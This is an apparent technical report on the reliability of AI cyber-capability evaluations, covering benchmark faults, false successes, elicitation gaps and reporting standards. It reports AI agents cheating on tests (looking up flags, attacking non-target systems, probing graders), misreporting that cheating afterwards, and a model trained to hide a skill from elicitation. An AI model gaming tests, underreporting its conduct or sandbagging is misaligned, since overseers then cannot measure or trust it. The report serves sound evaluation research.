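Estimates of false successes on Cybench vary widely. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported that agents had solved tasks by cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs. In Milner and colleagues' data, 31.0% of the flags recovered on Cybench had no support, which is roughly a tenth of all runs. Much of the difference is probably due to what each team counted. CAISI counted cases where agents searched online for flags and solutions, whereas Milner and colleagues also counted flags that agents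 came across in the environment. The teams also tested different models, and CAISI calls its figure a lower bound. Testers who quote either figure should state which definition it uses.

### Attempts to cheat

In AISI's cheating study, published in July 2026, five models each had 475 cyber runs. An AI monitor searched the transcripts for shortcuts that went outside a task's scope or broke its rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the share of runs with an attempt:

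| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs are independent, the highest and lowest rates differ by about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, but the differences between adjacent rates could be. Cheating didn't increase with capability, and AISI thinks it depends largely on how each developer trains its models. Common forms of cheating were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

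The rates in the table count attempts to cheat, most of which seem to fail. CAISI found that every model it checked on Cybench had tried to guess flags, some in most of their attempts, and that no guess worked. AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge none of its published results includes a successful cheat. AISI also says its monitor may miss cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

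Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check. They didn't consistently mention what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning was also unreliable. In many runs it didn't discuss the cheating step, and in some the model considered whether the step would be cheating and then took it anyway. Testers therefore need to read the log of the agent's commands and the replies it received.

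### CVE-Bench before and after repair

CVE-Bench, the set of 40 web flaws, has the clearest published figures on how repairs change a cyber score. *Establishing Best Practices* describes two faults that raised scores in the benchmark's original version. In one type of attack, the agent had to extract information by making the database pause. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log but didn't check that the command had run, which inflated success by 32.5%. In another, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but it could also pass by contacting that server directly. Once the researchers closed this shortcut, success rates fell by 10%. If these are percentage points, they correspond to 13 and 4 of the 40 tasks.

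Later versions of CVE-Bench include these repairs, but scores from earlier versions are still cited. *CyberEvolver* lists GPT-5.3-Codex's score as 90%, which OpenAI measured on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0. Unless OpenAI had fixed the same faults in its own copy, some of those successes may be false.

CAISI found another fault in its internal version, which contains some private tasks. A task might require the agent to crash a server through a specific flaw, but the grader only checked whether the server had stopped responding. Several models overwhelmed the server with data instead. At least 4.8% of the runs passed by bypassing the intended flaw. CAISI's prompt had not told the agent to use that flaw, so the mistake was partly CAISI's. The new prompt includes this rule and a warning that breaking it counts as a failure.

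### Ten broken tasks in a hundred

Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken. In six, the target service never starts, so no model can solve them. In the other four, the flag is in a readable file, and the model being tested finds it every time. The model also solves 45 of the 90 sound tasks.

| What the tester does | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 of 100 | 49.0% |
| Removes the six unsolvable tasks | 49 of 94 | 52.1% |
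| Removes the four tasks with exposed flags | 45 of 96 | 46.9% |
| Removes all ten | 45 of 90 | 50.0% |
| Repairs all ten and reruns them, and the model solves three | 48 of 100 | 48.0% |

The uncorrected score is nearly right only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. A tester who reads only the failures corrects for the dead services but misses the exposed flags, which makes the score less accurate. This is an easy mistake to make because testers are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a success.

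Removing broken tasks instead of repairing them can leave an easier test. The large audit of 168 benchmarks found that tasks with complicated environments and grading were more likely to have major problems, and such tasks may also be harder, as in this example.

Faults also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a weaker model solves 27 of the 90 sound tasks and never looks for readable files. It scores 27% on all 100 tasks, 22 points behind the stronger model, but the gap on the sound tasks alone is 20 points. If all ten broken tasks had been unsolvable, the recorded gap would have been 18 points.

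### The checks in order

**1. Testers should run a reference solution before testing.** The known solution that testers run to check the tool set can also check the task, if it runs with the agent's permissions and the grader has to accept its answer. Testers should also run one agent that does nothing and another that submits a wrong answer, and confirm that both fail. Trial runs like these exposed CVE-Bench's forbidden-server fault, because agents passed that check every time. Testers should then search everything the agent can read for the flag. CAISI learned only afterwards that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file.

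Language models can help find broken tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a tool that looks for contradictions among each task's instructions, environment, reference solution and grader. It can check 50 complex tasks with five models for under $15, and it found defects that several rounds of human review had missed. If some tasks have no reference solution, the tester should report both the total number of tasks and the number known to be solvable.

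**2. Checking the environment's health during the runs.** A small script can contact the target every minute and log the result. If the target goes down, the logged times help show whether the agent caused it. Crashing the target through a clumsy attack is a mistake that would also set back a real attacker, but a server that stops by itself is not evidence about the agent's ability.

**3. Infrastructure errors should have their own label, separate from failures, refusals and runs that hit a limit.** The tester should write the rule for using it before seeing any scores. Erdem's first draft had no such label, so it counted 39 overload errors as refusals. The tester should rerun every run with the label, including those that succeeded, because rerunning only the failures gives the model extra attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and the tester reruns one failure in five, the score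 rises to about 34% with no change in skill.

**4. Review transcripts of both failures and successes.** Glazunov and Brand found the unintended crash in Naptime's test programs by reviewing their results, and the misconfigured router on Zero Energy likewise affected successful runs. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many transcripts a tester needs to read. If a fault affects a share r of runs and a reviewer spots it with probability s, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

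(1 − r × s)^n

For r = 5% and s = 80%, which they assume for a human reviewer, this falls below 5% at about 75 transcripts. For an AI scanner with s = 50%, it takes about 120. So 75 clean transcripts are good evidence that a fault affects less than 5% of runs, but they can't rule out a fault in one task in a hundred.

AI scanners are useful for choosing which runs a person should review, but not yet for making the final judgment. Mohl and colleagues' scanner for tool failures caught 74% of human-confirmed cases with GPT-5.4 and 17% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even with GPT-5.4, only about one in six of its flags was correct. On CVE-Bench, scanners looking for leaked answers wrongly flagged nearly every run, because the tasks require agents to look for hidden information. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewer models became much more reliable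 when given the intended solution for comparison. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends making the scanner cite the passages it relies on, which helps people check its claims. For runs that last many hours, *Transect* (2026) offers a tool that summarizes the activities in the transcript and links back to the source.

Simple keyword searches are no substitute for transcript review. Milner and colleagues searched the commands that first produced each flag, and their search marked 28.2% of the genuine solves and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious. The trial runs in step 1 are still necessary because some faults, such as a grader that accepts a wrong result, may not show up in the transcript.

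CAISI suggests discarding runs in which the agent cheated if they are rare, and scoring them as failures if they are common. If a model solves 45 of 100 tasks but cheats on five of those 45, it scores 40.0% when the five count as failures and 42.1% when the tester discards them. Closing the loophole and rerunning the five tasks would measure skill better, because the model might have solved some of them honestly.

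**5. Testers should repair the tasks, then rerun every model on them, including models that passed the faulty version.** They should publish the scores from before and after the repair, along with the benchmark's version number. One round of repairs isn't enough. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes the repair of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, notes that tasks can break after release when the packages or websites they depend on change. New models may also find shortcuts that older ones missed. Testers should therefore rerun the reference solutions before each new round of testing and review successes again for each new model.

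## Estimating how far a published result understates ability

Repairing a benchmark makes its scores accurate for the setup the tester chose, but doesn't show how much better the model could have done in another setup. Nobody observes a model's best possible score, so testers have to infer the elicitation gap.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on representative tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring out those answers. It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

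Repeating a failed test doesn't solve this. If a model fails K independent runs, its chance of success per run is at most 1 − α^(1/K), with confidence 1 − α. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise their limits, calculates this bound for 16 failures at 90% confidence and gets 13.4%. But the bound applies only to the setup that was tested, and the same model might succeed half the time with a larger budget.

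### Raising one setting until the score stops rising

The simplest method is to raise one setting, such as the token budget, and see whether the score keeps rising. If it is still rising at the largest value tested, the model's best score is higher than the one measured. If it levels off, that shows only that raising that setting further doesn't help while everything else stays the same. With Meta's buffer-overflow prompt, GPT-4 Turbo would probably have levelled off at about 0.50 however many attempts it had, yet it scored 1.00 in Naptime.

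It can also be hard to tell whether a curve has levelled off, because there are so few long runs that one late success can change the answer. AISI at first reported that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on its practice networks at the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later found that on one of them, The Last Ones, the model had stopped improving before that limit.

The budget at which scores level off also grows over time. METR (2024) found that its GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that scores level off for models from every release period, but at larger budgets in later periods. Testers therefore can't reuse last year's limit without checking it on this year's models.

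### Changing parts in a full grid

When testers want to know how much several changes add, they often add or remove one at a time. This gives the wrong answer if the changes affect each other. A full grid tests every combination. *APT-Agent* (2026) reports one for an agent that carries out test attacks and has two optional modules, one that corrects faulty commands and one that cuts repeated actions. Each combination had 70 runs:

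| | Correction module on | Correction module off |
|---|---|---|
| Other module on | 59 successes | 50 successes |
| Other module off | 46 successes | 38 successes |

Removing the modules one at a time reduces successes by 9 and 13, or 22 in total, and removing both reduces them by 21. The modules hardly affect each other, so testing them one at a time would have been enough here. That method would have failed on Naptime's memory-corruption tests, where adding the harness and the extra attempts one at a time understates their joint effect and removing them one at a time overstates it.

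Results from Ji and colleagues may reflect a similar effect. On some puzzles, their agent did worse with one of its two parts removed than a baseline agent that had neither. They concluded that the parts were critical for those puzzles, but one part may also hurt performance when the other is missing, or the runs may have been unlucky.

The number of combinations in a full grid doubles with each optional part, so four parts need 16. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) halves this by using eight combinations, chosen so that the effect of each part can be separated from interactions between pairs. The pair interactions are still mixed up with each other, so this design can reveal that some parts interact without always showing which ones.

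### Testing an old model in a newer harness

A tester can also rerun a model that already has a published score in a harness built later. If the model is the same, the original result understated its ability by at least the rise in score. Palisade's re-test of GPT-4o met this condition, but many before-and-after comparisons don't. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the company's private hard tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% late that year. Each figure averages the best models of its time, and the harnesses changed too, so the rise doesn't show how much the earlier tests understated ability. RAND also changed both the model and the harness when it repeated its challenges with Claude Code.

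METR kept the model fixed, running GPT-4 on 195 mostly general tasks in harnesses that roughly followed a year of its own development work. The score rose from 30% in the simplest harness to 38% in the most elaborate, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a newer or more complicated harness can also lower a score.

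Re-testing comes late, sometimes after the original model is no longer available. *CTFusion* had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of one comparison for this reason.

### Palisade's two contests

Testers can also invite outsiders to beat their score. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how Palisade and the training company Hack The Box opened two CTF competitions to AI agents in March 2025. The agents competed against human teams.

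The AI vs. Humans competition lasted 48 hours and had 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering, all of which an agent could solve without contacting another machine. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one puzzle, including six AI teams. A week later, the Cyber Apocalypse competition offered 62 puzzles of many kinds. Of its 8,129 teams, 3,994 solved at least one puzzle. Only two AI teams took part, Palisade and the makers of an agent called CAI.

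| Agent | Built by | AI vs. Humans: solved of 20 (rank) | Cyber Apocalypse: solved of 62 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security startup | 19 (20th) | 20 (859th) |
| Claude Code with a CTF prompt | Palisade | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| FCT | Team from an AI company | 19 (30th) | – |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 (33rd) | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 (34th) | – |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 (65th) | – |
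| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |
| Aider | Palisade | – | 3 (2,953rd) |

CAI finished in the top 5% of registered teams in the first contest and in about the top 10% in the second. Based on the second contest, Petrov and Volkov estimate that AI agents could solve half of the puzzles that take a typical human participant about an hour.

Palisade presents the results as support for crowdsourcing. It set the first contest's difficulty so that React&Plan, a version of its agent from the InterCode-CTF re-test, would solve about half of the 20 puzzles. React&Plan solved 14, and three outside teams solved 19. If Palisade had relied on React&Plan alone, it would have underestimated the best agents by 25 percentage points. However, Palisade's other entry, an ordinary coding agent with a prompt for CTF puzzles, also solved 19, so the outside teams didn't beat the best in-house entry.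 Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) describes the remaining puzzle as one that AI couldn't solve, so the contest was too easy to separate the top agents.

The difference was much larger in the second contest, where CAI solved 20 puzzles and Palisade's best agent solved five. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two-thirds of the puzzles required contacting an external machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its harness to do. An in-house team could probably have fixed that with more time, although part of the purpose of outside teams is to find such oversights.

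The paper calls the $7,500 prize pool cost-effective, but the prizes didn't cover all the work. CAI's makers had spent about 500 hours developing their harness, which would cost $30,000 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues estimate for a professional tester. They won $750, according to *CAI* (2025). The person behind Imperturbable spent only 17 hours and solved as many puzzles as CAI in the first contest. Recruitment was also uncertain. Palisade invited 14 teams, including nine security startups, and two accepted, neither a startup. Four others signed up on their own.

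Contests like these show what the best available agents can do, but the paper compares whole agents, so it doesn't measure the elicitation gap of any one model. To do so, the organisers would have to give every team the same model and budget, then compare the best entry with the published score. They would also need to rerun the winning agent on fresh puzzles, because the top score among several entries is partly luck.

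### Light further training

When prompts aren't enough, evaluators can also train the model briefly on examples of the task, as Greenblatt and colleagues describe. This can reveal skills that prompting misses, but heavier training may also teach new ones. The score would then reflect what an attacker with training access could build, which is more than the released model can do.

In METR's GPT-4 study, the raw pretrained model solved 5% of tasks, while the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools solved 30% in the same simple harness. That training was extensive, and METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Still, a tester who gets an early, half-finished version of a model should expect its score to greatly understate the model's ability.

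### Checking the methods on a planted ability

None of these methods shows how much ability it has missed. To find out, researchers can hide a known ability in a model and see how much of it a method recovers.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. On programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Demonstrations from a mediocre model left performance well short of the original. Training only by rewarding right answers worked on programming but poorly on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward.

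Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ran a similar experiment on a security task. The model had to find the flaw in a short piece of C or C++ code. They compared an open-weight Qwen model with several altered versions that withhold flaws a weaker reviewer would miss. The table gives the share of these harder flaws that each version reported:

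| What the testers did | Original model | Password-locked version | Version built to resist elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 71.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Added a worked example | 81.0% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Had a weaker model question it for ten rounds | 76.5% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained it briefly on unrelated conversations | 32.0% | 31.4% | 3.3% |
| Trained it very briefly on a weaker model's answers to the task | 23.5% | 61.4% | 7.8% |

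For the password-locked version, the best method recovered a score of 61.4%, about 86% of the original model's 71.2%. The same training cut the original model's score to 23.5%, so using it on a model that was hiding nothing would have badly underestimated that model's ability. Testers should keep the highest score from any method rather than assume that the most invasive one gives the best estimate.

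The resistant version is more worrying. It named the correct flaw in its private reasoning about as often as the original model did, yet no method in the table raised its score above 7.8%. After 512 training steps on unrelated conversations, eight times as many as in the table, it reported 40% of the harder flaws, but training beyond that made its answers incoherent. A tester who couldn't read the private reasoning and stopped training at the length used in the table would probably have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

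These recovery rates don't transfer directly to published cyber scores. Finke and colleagues used code snippets of under 300 lines, with no tools and no multi-step attack, and kept only flaws that the original model usually found. They also made the resistant version a deliberate worst case by training it against many of the methods they then tested. Most of the gaps in this report come from missing tools, small budgets and refusals, and Greenblatt and colleagues say that training-based elicitation doesn't measure what tools or a better harness would add. Their methods recovered least when good demonstrations were scarce and the model seldom succeeded by itself. That finding probably does carry over, because the hardest cyber tasks meet both conditions.

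A planted ability is best used to check the testers. A colleague can lock a model known to solve, say, 60% of a private puzzle set, and the evaluation team can try to recover that score without knowing it. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) suggested a check with a password-locked model.

### Turning a published score into a range

Suppose a company publishes a score of 40 out of 100 tasks, with one run per task. The logs show that four of the 40 successes came from a flag left in a readable file and that eight of the failed tasks were impossible to solve. That leaves 88 sound tasks, 36 of them solved.

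In a small trial, the model solved 40% of the tasks on which a run had hit the token limit when it was given a larger budget. The company also ran a helpful-only variant on the 12 refused tasks with the original budget. The variant solved five, ran out of tokens on five and failed on two.

| What happened in the published run | Tasks | Solved at least | Best guess | Solved at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
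| Genuine success | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Stopped by the token limit | 20 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Refused | 12 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Wrong answer or gave up | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 41 (47%) | 51 (58%) | 66 (75%) |

The best guess is that the model could have solved seven of the refused tasks, which is the five that the variant solved plus 40% of the five on which it ran out of tokens.

Multiplying a separate correction factor for each problem can overstate ability when the problems overlap. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and 26 runs hit the token limit, six of them on unsolvable tasks. Solving 40% of the 26 would raise the score from 40% to 50.4%, a factor of 1.26. The five extra successes on refused tasks give a factor of 1.125, and dropping the eight unsolvable tasks gives 1.087. Multiplying 40% by all three gives about 62%, which is too high because it credits the agent with solving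 some of the unsolvable tasks.

This is close to 58% only because the errors partly cancel. The product treats the six unsolvable tasks as ones that a larger budget might solve, and it still counts the four false successes. It also leaves out the refused tasks that need both changes, since fixing a refusal doesn't help if the run then hits the token limit. The factors don't carry over to other scores. Applied to a published score of 70%, the same three factors would give 108%. In AISI's illustration, a larger budget raises a model's score from 5% to 30%. Applying that sixfold increase to a score of 40% would give 240%.

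Assigning each task to one row avoids double counting and keeps the result below 100%. The 75% figure could still be too low, because a better harness or more attempts might solve some of the 20 tasks in the last row. The range also doesn't account for chance, which matters if the tasks represent a larger set of similar ones. For 36 successes in 88 tasks, the 95% interval alone runs from about 31% to 51%.

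### Whether published results mostly understate

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is only a lower bound, so most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares harnesses on general tasks, notes that METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for the same reason. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies the idea to academic papers. It argues that a claim about a model is really about a test configuration if the elicitation isn't described, and it calls the resulting shortfall in the literature the publication elicitation gap.

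The evidence for large gaps is narrower than these statements suggest. Petrov and Volkov cite two examples, Naptime and InterCode-CTF, to support the claim that earlier evaluations underestimated models. Both began with very restrictive setups and showed large gains. Re-tests that find small gains attract little attention, so these well-known cases probably exaggerate the typical gap. *Frontier Lag* also credits METR with showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version. But in METR's 2024 study of GPT-4, the gain from OpenAI's further training was about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and the gain from METR's own harness work was about a third of that. METR said it had favoured tasks on which its agents could make some progress, which may have inflated the differences.

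Some errors make scores too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training on test data as one way that cyber benchmarks overstate ability, and weak elicitation as one way they understate it. Irregular's chart of the best Cybench scores, which rise from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, includes older results that were later adjusted downwards because of contamination. False successes can also inflate scores, and 16% of the flags that Milner and colleagues traced had no support from an attack or from the model's own reasoning. Harness developers also have a reason to publish their best-performing configuration, as with D-CIPHER's two headline figures.

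Stronger models may need less help from the harness, which would shrink that part of the gap between measured and actual ability. But AISI finds that newer models gain more from larger budgets. For current models, the main causes of understatement have probably shifted from poor prompts and missing tools to small budgets and refusals.

The claim that a published result understates ability therefore holds best for new, private tasks with a modest token limit, where most failures are ambiguous and few successes are false. It is much weaker for old public puzzles. A 90% score on those can understate ability on the same test by at most ten points, and recall or exposed flags could easily inflate it by as much. Whether to adjust a score upwards depends on which kind of test produced it.

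### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a measured score and the level it considers dangerous, to allow for what the test missed. If the company in the example treats 60% as dangerous, its published 40% seems to leave a margin of 20 points. The best guess of 58% leaves only 2 points, and the top of the range is well above 60%.

METR's guidelines are meant to reduce the unknown part before anyone sets a margin. They separate spurious failures, such as refusals, crashes and formatting mistakes, from real ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. Under the guidelines, testers should fix spurious failures and rerun them, or count them as successes. They should try to fix real failures on separate practice tasks, then leave any that still occur in the scored test as they are. Testers then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result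 much and that their margin is sufficient. METR recommends checking these declarations later by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with what agents achieve. It described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

The EU's code of practice requires developers to quantify a safety margin in their pre-release assessment, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The margin must take into account gaps in the evaluations and the risk that someone gets around the safeguards. The summary gives no figure for it. Percentage points are a poor unit for the margin, because ten points mean something different at a score of 10% than at 85%. A multiple of a time horizon or of an attacker's budget is easier to relate to a real threat.

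### How long an estimate stays valid

An estimate for one model goes out of date as harnesses improve and tokens get cheaper, even though the model stays the same. Roughly a year of METR's harness work added eight points to GPT-4's score on general tasks, while Palisade needed five weeks to bring GPT-4o to more than 90% on InterCode-CTF. The size of the gain probably depends on how poor the starting setup was. A result from an already good harness should stay accurate longer, which is another reason to elicit the model's ability properly the first time.

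An estimate of what attackers can do with any available model goes out of date much faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. If a developer's margin is a factor of four in time horizon, it covers two doublings, which take 16 months at the earlier rate and about nine at the later one. A developer who used the November estimate to schedule a re-test for the end of that margin would have run it about seven months late.

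The limits on an attacker are harder to define for open-weight models. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* explains that a developer can't choose a test team that represents the entire machine-learning research community. The developer can instead forecast improvements, or keep a fixed copy of the deployment and repeat the elicitation on it as methods change. AISI also sees elicitation experiments as a possible low-cost way to forecast later capabilities. Re-testing on a fixed date is simple, but the test should happen sooner if a harness clearly beats the tester's own, token prices fall steeply, or a model's weights are released.

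## Reporting a cyber result and reading one

In the last example, turning a published 40% into a range took details that only the company had, such as which runs hit the token limit and which tasks were impossible. Most readers have only what the tester publishes, so a report should describe the setup well enough for them to make the same corrections.

### What to publish with the score

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
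|---|---|
| Exact model version, test date and active safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of Cybench before an account check and 87.2% after it |
| Harness, with its version, memory method and stopping rule | A different harness can reverse a ranking |
| Tools and prompt | A missing library or a vague instruction looks like inability |
| Network access and any information supplied | The agent may have started with a description of the flaw, or found a published solution |
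| Every limit: tokens, turns, time, money and submissions | Any of them can end a run that would have succeeded |
| Whether the agent learned that it had succeeded | Without that signal, an agent may stop too early |
| Runs per task, and how they combine into a score | One success in ten tries is an easier target than a high average |
| Human help | An expert may have supplied the missing skill |
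| Number of tasks, including those excluded or repaired | Palisade's agent solved 95% of 85 tasks, or 81% of the original 100 |
| Separate counts of refusals, infrastructure errors and false successes | Each changes the score without showing a change in skill |
| Elicitation effort, including changes that didn't help | A zero after an afternoon's work is much weaker evidence than a zero after a month's |
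| Whether the score was still rising at the largest budget | A rising score is only a lower bound, which is why AISI favours publishing the whole curve |

A tester can report all of this in one paragraph. Suppose model X succeeded in 38% of 320 runs, five on each of 64 tasks, and solved 31 tasks at least once. The provider's classifiers were off, but the model's own refusals were intact. Each run had up to 50 million tokens, a shell and Python, but no internet access, human help or signal that the model had succeeded. The tester excluded six broken tasks, counted nine refused runs as failures and spent two weeks improving the harness. Four of the 31 solved tasks needed more than 25 million tokens.

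Refusals have little effect on the 38% result, since counting all nine as successes would add only about 3 points. The token budget matters more, because the last doubling produced four new solves.

When a report leaves out a detail of the test setup, the reader can often still guess the direction of the error. If it doesn't state the token limit, the score may be too low. If it doesn't say whether the model had internet access, the score may be too high, especially on old public puzzles. If it omits both, the reader can't tell which way to adjust.

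### Published standards and their legal force

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its checklist for elicitation experiments in July 2025. Its steps include choosing a baseline and a type of analysis, running a pilot study and guarding against data leaks. They also include fixing glaring failures, making sure models use their tools properly and trying every prompting technique that might help. Within AISI, researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. Published reports should do the same, because the best of 20 changes tried will look good partly by luck.

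*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that comparisons between models on long tasks are valid only if the tester discloses the harness and either uses the same one for every model or varies it systematically. The researchers ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks, twice each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. They calculate that the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

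That ratio depends heavily on the study's design. The researchers picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, and harnesses that ranged from deliberately minimal to elaborate. They also report six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point. Still, an effect of 8.5 points is large enough to mislead someone who doesn't know about it, so the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the ratio.

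The paper proposes a "Harness Card" with seven groups of fields: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The execution fields include network access, time limits and the maximum number of steps, and the context fields include how the harness summarises old material. The governance fields include the points where a person must approve an action. The card would be a good start for a cyber report, but its minimum fields don't cover the model's safeguards, the number of runs or the excluded tasks.

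Official guidance on testing agents is less settled. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft meant for voluntary adoption. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on agent reliability. The NAAIMES guide of July 2026 leaves harness design and test isolation to other documents, including the NIST draft and a protocol from METR. None of these documents is binding.

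The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that avoids underestimating the model and matches what realistic misusers could achieve. It doesn't prescribe a token budget or a harness, so two signatories could still produce scores that can't be compared. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office, so it may see details that the public doesn't.

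### Reading the Zero Energy result

AISI's test on the Zero Energy range, published on 1 December 2026, is a good result to check against the list because AISI disclosed many of the test conditions. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it, according to Engadget, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

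The agents had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Help Net Security gives the medians from AISI's technical report, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the run counts:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
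| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

**Time and cost.** GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget, but some headlines gave five hours as the time the model needed. The median better describes a typical run. The fastest run matters to an attacker who starts 12 runs at once and needs only one to succeed, although that attacker also pays for the other 11 until they stop.

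The median run used 73.1 million tokens, which works out to roughly $2.30 per million. AISI's earlier CTF runs, with limits of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average. A token budget is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would spend unless the report also gives the cost.

A model that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs may still fail sometimes, since the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 74% to 100%. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI was right to leave that run out of the success rate and to disclose it, since counting it as a failure would have given 92%.

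GPT-5.6 Sol's zero is harder to interpret. Even 12 failures in 12 runs would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. AISI says it tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, but Sol refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests even without classifiers. Before treating the zero as a lack of skill, a reader needs to know whether Sol attempted the attack in each run.

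The router fault made the test easier than AISI intended, because it let the agents make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what the models could do after reaching the internal services, not whether they could have reached them from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

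**Network access.** AISI ran the test with the internet off. The agents couldn't look up research or download tools, which most real attackers can do, but they also couldn't affect outsiders. In its July 2026 tests, AISI had left the internet on, and agents acted against real people and organisations. Readers need to know about this difference when comparing the two sets of results.

Help Net Security lists several ways the range was weaker than a well-run company network. It had automated endpoint protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

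Other differences may have made the range harder to attack than a typical company's network. It had no real users, who make mistakes, and none of the old, forgotten systems that attackers often exploit. It also had no cloud services, which most companies rely on and which could make a real network either easier or harder to attack.

AISI calls this result a floor, saying that a better harness, a larger budget or human steering could improve it. It also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools in ways it hadn't seen on earlier ranges, and takes this as a sign that their capabilities probably exceed what it measured. But GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is 100%, so better elicitation could only make its attacks there cheaper or faster, or improve its results on a harder range.

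The token limit also matters less than usual for Astra. Every completed Astra run succeeded, so no token or time limit can have turned a potential success into a failure, though this doesn't hold for Sol.

### Claims that go beyond the test

News coverage can easily obscure the conditions behind a result, as it did with Zero Energy. Mathur describes that range as a simulated attack on "a small, weakly defended company network", but with stronger security controls. AISI's post uses that phrase to describe The Last Ones, the older range.

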